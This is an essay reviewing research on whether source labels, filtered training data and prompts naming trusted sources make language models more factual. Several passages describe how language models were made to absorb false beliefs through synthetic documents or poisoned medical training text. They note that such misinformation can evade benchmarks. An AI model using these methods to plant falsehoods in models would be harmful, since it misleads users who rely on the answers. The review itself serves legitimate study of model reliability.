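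*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), partly revised the finding on quality scores. The training collection contained only pages rated 3 or higher, so whole-number scores sorted them into three groups. *Beyond URLs* used two-digit scores and averaged 47.3%, against 46.7% for standard training. Using an address and a fine-grained score together brought no lasting benefit. The full address averaged 47.7%, against 47.2% for the site name alone, probably because the rest of an address often describes the page's topic.

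In another version, the researchers put the score at the end of each document so that the model had to predict it, which it did very accurately. This supports one assumption of the mixture argument, that a model can recognise the kind of source from the text alone. But the score is an estimate of how educational a page is, made by a classifier trained on another model's ratings, so a clear, well-organised page could score highly even if it gave the wrong dose of a drug.

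Labels can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes tests on artificial languages with 32 possible grammars, in which labels revealed some or all of the choices that determined the grammar. According to Fan and colleagues' summary in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with labels helped only if the later prompt was long enough to show which grammar applied, and could hurt when the prompt was short. They found a gain with five solved examples in the prompt but hardly any without, which fits this pattern. The pattern may also explain why Fact Monster's address helped so much in zero-shot prompts, which gave the model little other information.

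### Learning that a source is unreliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) created labels that, unlike those above, marked a source as right or wrong, and tested them in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model that already knew about many famous people. They replaced the people's names with random aliases. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, a training question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents stated who each alias stood for. Each of these definitions began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. The tags had no inherent meaning, so the model could learn which one to trust only by combining information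 from different documents.

In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without questions. When then asked about the new people, the model did better on aliases that had come with the reliable tag, although nothing else distinguished them from the others. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. It disappeared when the tags in the first stage had been right only half the time.

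This comes closer to trust than anything in the web-address experiments, but it has some odd features. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one. Perhaps it had mostly learned to ignore the unreliable tag, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. In another version, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones.

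The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations as it read a question, to identify which tag had introduced the alias. The probe failed in the main set-up, so the tag had apparently affected how much the model learned from each definition without leaving a record that the model could use later. If so, a model prompted to use only the reliable tag would have no way to tell which definitions had carried it. But the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in each definition, so whether a model keeps such a record may depend on something as minor as word order.

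### Text marked as false

A developer could mark bad documents in plain English instead of with a random tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried a simple version, in which definitions said that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. Tests that asked for the name showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but tests that asked about details such as the country where the person lived did not.

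*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested marked text on a larger scale. The study trained Llama 3.3 70B, which already followed instructions, on about 40,000 generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). The model then used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Disclaimers saying the content was false reduced the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but barely affected its belief in plausible ones, for which users most need a warning to work.

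The researchers also tested an instruction similar to a source instruction. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced its belief in the false claims it had learned in training. The same instruction made the model drop a false claim much more often when the claim appeared only in the prompt.

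A trained label can also have a strong effect without any connection to truth. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents, each preceded by a tag containing a claim that the document treated as true. When they then put new false claims in the tag, the model stated them as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9% before the training.

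### From small models to chatbots

The evidence on accuracy comes from models much smaller than a commercial chatbot. Gao and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training with addresses raised accuracy by 0.2 points for the smallest model, 1.0 for the one with 1.6 billion parameters and 0.6 for each of the two larger ones. These gains are too uneven to predict the effect on a modern chatbot. Gao and colleagues report the effect of addresses in the prompt only for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

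Their benchmarks also measure things other than factuality. One tests whether the model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, and another tests whether it can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. All of them are multiple choice, so the model can't add wrong details as it might in a full answer.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues had their models write freely and asked GPT-4o to rate the text from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Adding Encyclopedia Britannica's web address to history prompts raised the rating of the model trained with web addresses from 5.70 to 5.80. Adding a medical news site's address to health prompts lowered its rating from 8.19 to 8.14. Ratings rose more when the researchers amplified the label's effect. They did this by taking the difference the label made to the model's score for each possible next token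 and multiplying it by 1.5.

A better rating didn't guarantee correct facts. When its effect was exaggerated, the medical address led the model to continue "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and the X-ray. But insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg.

Little is known about what happens to these effects in post-training. Gao and colleagues didn't study this, and Fan and colleagues leave open in *Beyond URLs* whether labels could help at that stage. Post-training might weaken the link between a label and the text that followed it, since it teaches the model to answer everyone in much the same style, or it might strengthen the link by teaching the model to act on requests about sources.

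Labelled training is no longer limited to small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters that was pretrained with the content type, language, domain and source placed before each document. The labels were meant to make training more efficient, but researchers could use such a model to test whether source labels still affect its answers after post-training. They would also need to test ordinary requests such as "rely only on the FDA", because these look nothing like the training labels and the model would have to connect the two.

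## Experiments that train only on selected sources

Developers can train a model only on reputable sources by leaving all others out of its training data. A user who writes "rely only on reputable sources" may picture such a model, but a prompt can't produce one. Testing a model trained this way helps show whether the user's instruction would make answers much more factual if a model followed it perfectly.

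### How developers choose training text

Most training text comes from web archives such as Common Crawl. Developers add sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and discard much of the web text. One open collection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*).

Developers often use a quality classifier to decide which pages to keep. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers choose a small set of good documents, train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages with the highest scores. A high score means that a page resembles the chosen documents, but nobody checks whether its claims are true.

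Judging text by its resemblance to selected sources can be misleading. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used a Google classifier that treated Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. Wikipedia scored highest and biomedical papers from PubMed scored low, although many users would want a chatbot to rely on those papers.

Other classifiers rate educational value, like the one that produced the quality scores Fan and colleagues used as labels. The classifier for the FineWeb-Edu collection scores pages from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, roughly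 5% to 7% of the pages passed the usual cut-off of 3 only after the rewriting. Changing a page to an encyclopedic style can therefore get it into the training data even when its information stays the same.

Filters also change the mix of subjects in the training data. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another web collection, nearly half of FineWeb-Edu falls into three subject categories, leaving less text about law, business and entertainment. CuraWeb's own filter rejected pages mainly for format problems such as garbled text and broken sentences, rather than for factual errors.

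A third approach is to train on synthetic data, which is text that a language model writes, often by turning web pages into textbook passages, exercises or questions with answers. This gives developers control over style and difficulty, but the text contains only the facts that the model includes.

### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and varying the age, quality or sources of the training text. In one set of runs, they removed web pages according to quality scores. The table shows the percent change in question-answering performance relative to training on everything.

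| Pages removed | Average | Academic questions | Biomedical questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 9% | +2.5 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −2.2 |
| Lowest-scoring 54% | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.7 | −6.7 |
| Highest-scoring 27% | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +2.1 |

Removing the worst pages helped more than removing half of the collection. The filter helped most with academic and biomedical questions, even though the classifier gives academic and biomedical text low scores. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score doesn't predict which questions a filter will help with.

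They then removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with books, papers, code and other text. Without the web pages from Common Crawl, performance fell by 4.8% on average and by 5.9% on academic questions. Without the academic papers, performance on academic questions rose by 2.2%, apparently because the general web covered the topics in these tests well enough. Specialist text mattered more in medicine, where removing PubMed lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

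Common Crawl was also the largest source, at 27% of the text, so some of the loss may come from having less training text. But removing books, which made up only 7%, still lowered scores by 2.7% on average. A bigger limitation is that the researchers trained every model further on question answering before testing it, and many of the questions came with a passage to read. The scores therefore reflect reading comprehension as well as recall.

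### Recall after more training on Wikipedia

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly in *AFCS*. They continued training OLMo-3, an open model, on 20 billion tokens of synthetic text based on Wikipedia. They produced one version of the text with WRAP, a standard method that rewrites passages in several styles, and another with their own method, which extracts individual facts and then writes text about each one. They tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects.

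| Model and test | Before | After WRAP | After fact-by-fact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, SimpleQA | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, PopQA | 23.1% | 25.7% | 29.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, SimpleQA | 5.9% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| 32 billion parameters, PopQA | 29.2% | 32.5% | 37.2% |

More training on a well-regarded source made the models more accurate, though extra training on any text might have produced some of the gain. WRAP and the fact-by-fact method started from the same Wikipedia articles, so the source's reputation can't explain why their results differed. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of facts each method kept. WRAP often dropped minor people and places, table rows and exact dates. In articles with at least 100 facts, it kept 61% of them, while the fact-by-fact method kept 83%.

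Even the best of these models got fewer than one in ten SimpleQA questions right, although Wikipedia contains the answers to most of them, according to *WRAP++* (2026). When that study gave OLMo-3-7B 128 attempts at each question, the model produced the right answer at least once for 34.8% of the questions before extra training on Wikipedia-based text and for 49.1% afterwards. Some of these right answers were surely lucky guesses, but a model may have learned noticeably more than it usually states. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) also concludes, from experiments with retrieval, that pretraining does not use all the knowledge in its data. A better prompt might therefore help, if it can make the right answer the most likely one.

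*It's All Training* (2026) comes closest to testing a model trained on only one reputable source. The researchers trained models with 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. One model was trained only on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and another on educational PDF documents. After some further training in how to answer questions, both scored about 25% on the four-option exam questions in MMLU, which is what guessing would score.

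A third model was trained on synthetic questions, answers and reasoning, most of which came from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It beat the other two by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. For models this small, the form of the training text mattered far more than how authoritative its source was. The third model still did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to its limited set of source articles.

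### Strong reasoning and weak recall in the Phi models

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to build a language model from carefully selected text. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), 40% of its pretraining was on synthetic text, 15% on rewritten web pages and 15% on filtered web pages. The rest was on code, academic papers, books and similar material.

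| Test | Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 did better in science and mathematics than GPT-4o, the much larger model that helped write its training text, but its score on SimpleQA was less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. The SimpleQA comparison with Phi-3 is less clear, because Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Abdin and colleagues say this lowered its F1 score, but they prefer the new behaviour.

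The Phi-4 Technical Report compares a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text with Phi-3 before post-training. The synthetic-only model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. In smaller trial runs, models trained on more filtered web pages than Phi-4's final mixture contains scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than models trained on that mixture, but 4.3 points lower on a coding test.

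A likely reason is that the same reasoning skills recur across many texts, while an individual fact may appear in only a few. A model can learn to solve equations from a modest number of well-written exercises because they all use the same rules. It can learn where a minor politician was born only if the training text includes that fact, preferably several times. Wang and colleagues found that selecting and rewriting text removes many such details.

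"Knowledge" can mean different things in these experiments. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), structured synthetic text improved scores on general knowledge and reading but did worse than web pages on tests of common sense. Synthetic textbooks may teach exam material well but still leave out obscure names and dates.

Phi-4 also invented facts. Abdin and colleagues report that when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but made-up name, the model sometimes wrote a biography. They suggest adding a search engine, which they say would reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

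Galactica, a model for scientific work that Meta released in November 2022, is an earlier example. Longpre and colleagues report that 84% of its training text was academic and only 7% came from the general web. It still produced convincing scientific prose with invented facts and references, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Training mostly on scientific text didn't prevent these errors, and nobody can say whether it reduced them without a matching model trained on ordinary web pages.

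### Quality against coverage

A filter that removes errors usually removes correct information too. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, describe this trade-off with a formula for a model's loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the quality of the data, for example the share free of corruption. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. A developer can lower the loss by raising either D or Q, but filtering raises Q and lowers D.

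In the paper's simple case, a model learns from yes-or-no labels, some of which are wrong at random. If the share of wrong labels is η, D examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. With 10% wrong, 1,000 examples are worth about 640 clean ones, so a filter that removed every error but kept only 500 of the examples would do more harm than good.

Mohri and colleagues found a similar trade-off in web text. They trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample, given enough training. The researchers measured how well the models predicted other text, not how many facts they got right. They estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would beat a filtered version only with about 10^30 computing operations,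 roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, so developers still have good reason to filter.

These measures treat training examples as interchangeable, but if a filter removes the only page that gives someone's birthplace, more clean text about other people cannot replace it. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions based on web pages that a quality classifier had scored low. Each question had at least two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth. The best of 32 models gave all the documented answers for only 52.4% of the questions. Models tended to do better when the less common answer appeared in more documents, so a filter that discards those documents probably makes a model's knowledge more one-sided.

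A separate question is how much false information a filter could remove. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to some MMLU questions and had a language model classify them. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. This was a small check on exam questions, and pages about popular myths would probably contain more false information.

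In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced a very small share of models' training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical statements but did about as well as unaltered models on standard medical tests. This is a strong reason to care about the sources in training data. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores could miss the problem, and a quality classifier might not filter out the false text if it is well written.

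### Why clean text doesn't end false answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that even if a developer removed every false statement from the training text, the model would still produce falsehoods after pretraining, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from their name. If the training text doesn't mention the birthday, the correct date looks no more plausible than the 364 wrong ones.

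Nobody can count the facts missing from the training text, but the number of facts that appear exactly once, called singletons, provides an estimate. Many singletons suggest that many other facts are missing. Alan Turing devised this method.

In an invented example, a collection contains 1 billion true statements of people's birthdays. It mentions 300 million people three times each and another 100 million once, so singletons make up 10% of the statements. A source filter then discards half of the statements, without regard to whom they mention. On average, 112.5 million of the people with three mentions will have exactly one left, and 50 million of the people with one mention will keep it. The remaining 500 million statements will then include 162.5 million singletons, or 32.5%.

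Of the *discarded* statements, the same share, 32.5%, are about people who no longer appear anywhere in the collection. The share of singletons is therefore a good estimate of how often a question like those in the original text would be about someone the model has never read about. In this example the filter tripled the problem, even though every statement it kept was true.

Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into a lower bound on the model's error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

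error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. In the example, the second and third terms come to about 1 percentage point. The bound is therefore about 9% before filtering and 31% afterwards, minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1 in w and how often those answers occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The bound applies even if the model doesn't answer every question, but a model that always writes "I don't know" has a δ so large that the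 bound no longer guarantees any errors.

The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each question has one correct answer chosen at random, and that this answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains mistakes. OLMo-3 scores low on questions that Wikipedia answers, which suggests that real models can also fail to retain facts from their training text.

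### Objections to the bound

Many facts do follow patterns, so a model can guess a birthplace from a name and be right more often than chance, as in the earlier example of the man with an Ethiopian name who died in Addis Ababa. The bound applies much better to birthdays than to drug doses, because a drug's dose resembles those of related drugs and appears in many documents. We can therefore learn very little from the share of singletons about a question like the one on paracetamol.

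The theory also defines truth oddly. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine its first version, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In that version, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, and all statements absent from the training text are equally likely to be facts. A myth that the source repeats would count as true. The theory can therefore explain why a model invents things, but developers can't use it to decide whether to prefer PubMed to a forum.

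*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which the rate of false output depended on both the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and the model's calibration. The size of each effect varied considerably between models and datasets, so a developer can't predict a model's error rate just by counting those facts.

The most important objection is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that false answers are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. Post-training can teach a model to give up calibration and say "I don't know", as Microsoft did with Phi-4. Das and Srivastava add that giving up calibration isn't enough, because in their analysis a model that makes statements not contained in its training text will very probably produce falsehoods.

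Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question when the model should decline to answer. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. Such an instruction can reduce false answers without any change in sources, if the model's confidence reasonably predicts whether it is right.

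## Prompt experiments without retrieval

People who use a commercial chatbot can't change how its developer trained it. With search off, they can only add words to the prompt.

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether naming a source helps a model that has no documents or search tool. They added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to prompts for ChatGPT and other models of the time. They hoped the models would repeat more of what they had memorised from Wikipedia and so invent less.

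### Measuring quotation

To check whether the models complied, the researchers devised QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. Software takes every sequence of 25 characters in an answer, each about five words long, and looks for it in a copy of Wikipedia:

QUIP-Score = 25-character sequences found in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

An answer scores 50% if half of its sequences appear in Wikipedia. Whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%. Random documents from the Pile, a mixed collection of training text, scored 17%, presumably because common phrases appear in many kinds of text.

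The score counts only exact wording and misses paraphrases, so Weller and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on grounding. A false answer can also score high. If a model copies a 200-character sentence from Wikipedia but gets one digit wrong, at most 25 of the sentence's 176 25-character sequences include the error. The sentence therefore still scores at least 151 ÷ 176, or about 86%.

### ChatGPT with and without Wikipedia's name

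ChatGPT answered questions from three datasets. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia websites, those in Natural Questions come from Google searches, and HotpotQA's combine facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT gave a short answer and then an explanation. The researchers measured accuracy in the short answer and quoting in the explanation. They scored TriviaQA and Natural Questions by exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word, and HotpotQA by a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

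| Text added after the question | Quoting on Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 77.8 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 78.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 76.6 | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| "Respond by using information from Wikipedia in your response." | 35.3 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 36.1 |
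| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 75.8 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 70.1 | 27.6 | 33.1 |

The "using only" prompt is closest to what the consumer guides recommend, and it clearly changed the wording of the answers. Quoting also rose from 28.3 to 30.4 on HotpotQA and from 24.1 to 28.0 on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum that call for long answers. But accuracy fell by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and rose by 1.0 on Natural Questions and 0.5 on HotpotQA.

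"Answer according to Wikipedia" did better, with gains of 1.0, 1.9 and 0.9 points. It was also the best of eight prompts that named Wikipedia, and the only one of them to beat the plain question on TriviaQA. The eight averaged 75.1 on TriviaQA, 32.4 on Natural Questions and 35.6 on HotpotQA, each slightly below the score with no added text. Someone who picks the winner after seeing the scores will pick up some luck along with any real effect. The TriviaQA test had about 7,000 questions, and two independent samples of that size could easily differ by a point by chance. (Both prompts faced the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller.)

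The fairest comparison in the table is between the two prompts that begin "Respond by using information from", because they differ only in the name of the source. On Natural Questions, naming Wikipedia instead of Reddit raised quoting by 8.8 points but accuracy by only 1.3. Accuracy rose by 0.5 and 1.1 points on the other sets. Naming Wikipedia may therefore improve accuracy, but it had a much larger effect on quoting. The mixture argument predicts this for a model that has mostly blended the information from its sources.

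Another prompt told ChatGPT to answer without any information from Wikipedia. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia pages, so a model that could set Wikipedia aside should have done very badly on them, but ChatGPT's score fell from 35.7 to 32.9. Its scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions each fell by 0.9 points.

Asking for a direct quote lowered scores by 7.7 points on TriviaQA and 5.3 on Natural Questions. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, since an exact-match test marks a correct answer inside a long quotation as wrong. The prompt also presented search results that didn't exist. A similar prompt, which told ChatGPT to go to Wikipedia's website and find quotes, scored 72.7 on TriviaQA and 31.7 on Natural Questions. With search off, the model can only imitate the quotations that users ask for.

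ChatGPT also gave its short answer before the explanation, so nothing it quoted in the explanation could help it reach that answer. Prompting the model to recall a relevant passage before answering might work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Other models and other sources

The results were more encouraging for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. With the "using only" prompt, its accuracy rose from 68.2 to 71.8 on TriviaQA, from 24.3 to 29.3 on Natural Questions and from 29.2 to 31.3 on HotpotQA. The gain on Natural Questions, a relative improvement of about 21%, is the paper's best evidence that a source instruction can help.

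It is less clear why the instruction helped text-davinci-003. Even without it, that model quoted Wikipedia more than ChatGPT did (38.7 against 32.8 on Natural Questions). This doesn't fit one possible explanation, that the instruction had less effect on ChatGPT because post-training had already taught it to write like a reference work. Weller and colleagues didn't try the Reddit prompt on text-davinci-003, so the improvement may have come from some other feature of the added sentence, such as encouraging shorter or more careful answers.

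The researchers report that the instruction improved both quoting and task performance for every model they evaluated. For three of the models, however, they asked for the short answer first and added the source instruction only when they asked for the explanation, so the instruction could not affect whether the short answers were right. They tested GPT-4 only on ELI5, where its quoting score rose from 21.0 to 24.7. ELI5 scores an answer by how closely its wording resembles a Reddit user's, so that test doesn't show whether GPT-4 became more accurate.

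Weller and colleagues then replaced Wikipedia with specialist sources. The medical questions came from PubMedQA, based on research abstracts, and MedQA, based on the US medical licensing exams. The tax questions asked whether a ruling followed from the facts of a case.

| Test and named source | Quoting: without → with | Accuracy: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, "According to PubMed" | 54.1 → 59.6 | 48.2 → 49.6 |
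| MedQA, "According to PubMed" | 45.1 → 45.9 | 53.3 → 54.0 |
| Tax cases, US tax code | 4.4 → 13.3 | 52.0 → 55.0 |

Accuracy rose in every test, which is mildly encouraging. But each tax question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and ChatGPT scored close to that with or without the instruction. Quoting three times as much tax law did little to help it apply the law. The researchers didn't name an unsuitable source in any of these tests, so again we can't separate the effect of naming PubMed from the effect of adding any phrase.

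Larger models responded more strongly to the instruction. In the Flan-T5 family, the small models quoted about as much with it as without it, and the largest quoted considerably more. OpenAI's smaller models quoted less when told to use Wikipedia. Instruction training also increased the effect. Quoting hardly changed in a version of T5 without this training but roughly doubled in the instruction-trained version. Both trends suggest that today's chatbots would readily change their wording, but the paper shows no such trend for accuracy.

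The instruction also worked better on popular topics, measured by how often the subject of a question and its answer appeared together in the training text. Models quoted more when the pair was common, and the instruction also produced a larger increase in quoting. Users probably need the most help with obscure questions, where the model has less to quote.

### From quoting to truth

The case for the instruction depends on quoted answers being true more often. Weller and colleagues sorted answers to Natural Questions into four bands by QUIP-Score and checked a sample of 50 from each by hand for hallucinations. From the lowest band to the highest, 20%, 22%, 12% and 6% of the answers contained them. The fall from 20% to 6% is a fall from 10 answers to 3, so the trend is plausible but the exact percentages are uncertain.

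Even a solid trend across answers wouldn't show that making a model quote more makes it more accurate, because popularity could explain both the quoting and the accuracy. A model's training data includes many pages about a famous person, so the model is more likely to get the facts right and also more likely to reproduce familiar sentences. Earlier research had already linked the same count of shared appearances to accuracy.

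Even if the link were entirely causal, the prompt's effect on hallucinations would be small. Between the second band and the top one, quoting rises by about 50 points and hallucinations fall by 16, or roughly 0.3 points for each point of quoting. The "using only" prompt raised quoting on Natural Questions by 4.2 points, so we'd expect hallucinations to fall by about 1.3 points. That is about the size of the changes in accuracy that ChatGPT showed.

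In one of the paper's examples, a better-grounded answer was wrong. A model had to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can" (the answer is "prevent forest fires"). When told to use Wikipedia, it answered "Only you can remember" and went on to explain human memory, using more phrases that occur in Wikipedia than it had without the instruction.

A stronger test of the link is to train a model to quote more and see whether it becomes more truthful. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024), from the same Johns Hopkins group, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, ranked them by QUIP-Score, and trained the model to prefer the ones that quoted Wikipedia more. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James, while the retrained model correctly named Kareem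 Abdul-Jabbar, in phrases largely taken from Wikipedia.

This training raised quoting on Natural Questions from 34.9 to 54.5. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The model gave slightly fewer informative answers, which the researchers interpreted as a greater tendency to decline. But it also improved from 30.2% to 32.8% on the multiple-choice version, where it could not decline. Its score on MMLU's exam questions fell by 0.7 points. Quoting Wikipedia therefore seems to help a little against popular myths, though this gain took a very large increase in quoting.

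Zhang and colleagues also re-tested the "using only" prompt on the original Llama model, where it barely increased quoting, from 34.9 to 36.2 on Natural Questions and from 26.8 to 28.0 on ELI5. The ELI5 answers also grew about a quarter longer. Sampling 32 answers and keeping the one that quoted most raised the score to 50.4 on Natural Questions, so the model could quote far more than it did with the prompt. The researchers didn't report exact-match accuracy.

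No one appears to have repeated the original experiment on a chatbot from 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because current models know more and follow instructions much better than the ChatGPT of 2023. Better instruction-following could make an instruction to use authoritative sources more useful, or it could just make the model imitate those sources more convincingly. The nearest recent evidence comes from tests of other short additions to the prompt.

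### Expert personas

Giving a model a persona, as in "You are an experienced pharmacist", relies on the same theory as telling it to "use medical sources". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas, from lawyers and ecologists to mothers and friends, on 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects. It used open models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

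None of the 162 personas did significantly better than giving the question alone. Most made no measurable difference, and some did worse. Personas that matched the subject did slightly better than those that didn't. Larger models were no more responsive to personas than small ones.

Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best persona for each question would raise accuracy considerably, but their automatic methods for choosing one in advance often did no better than picking at random. This helps explain why people come to believe in such prompts. Someone who tries several personas will often find one that fixes a wrong answer, though the same persona may not fix the next wrong answer.

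More recent results are mixed. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The models trained most heavily to follow such prompts lost the most accuracy. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that the persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

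In the same study, a science and engineering persona raised scores in its subject by 0.60 on MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers out of 10. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to a more structured format, which the grader scored higher, and say the persona added no knowledge. A mathematics persona led one model to miscount the outcomes of two dice on a question it had answered correctly without the persona.

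For models trained on long chains of reasoning, personas raised overall MT-Bench scores, but a mismatched expert helped about as much as the right one. The researchers attributed the gain to the extra text triggering more reasoning. Without the mismatched personas for comparison, the gain would have looked like a benefit of expertise.

*Principled Personas* (2025) is more favourable and found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. It also found that irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. I would therefore

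 expect small changes in either direction from an expert persona, depending on the model and the exact wording.

### Requests not to make things up

Some prompts ask for care without naming a source or an expert, such as the Tom's Guide prompt for "only verified information". Researchers seem not to have directly tested "do not hallucinate" by itself on current models, but they have tested prompts that help a model resist false information and prompts that let it decline to answer.

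Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, added one invented medical detail to otherwise ordinary clinical cases. GPT-5 accepted the detail or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A prompt designed to prevent this cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

That is a far bigger effect than any source instruction has had on recall, but the task is different because the falsehood was in the prompt, where the model could detect that it didn't match anything familiar. Slocum and colleagues found the same contrast between false claims in the prompt and false claims learned in training. Asking for caution may therefore help a lot when a user pastes in a dubious claim, but a question that asks for a drug dose from memory contains no such claim to detect.

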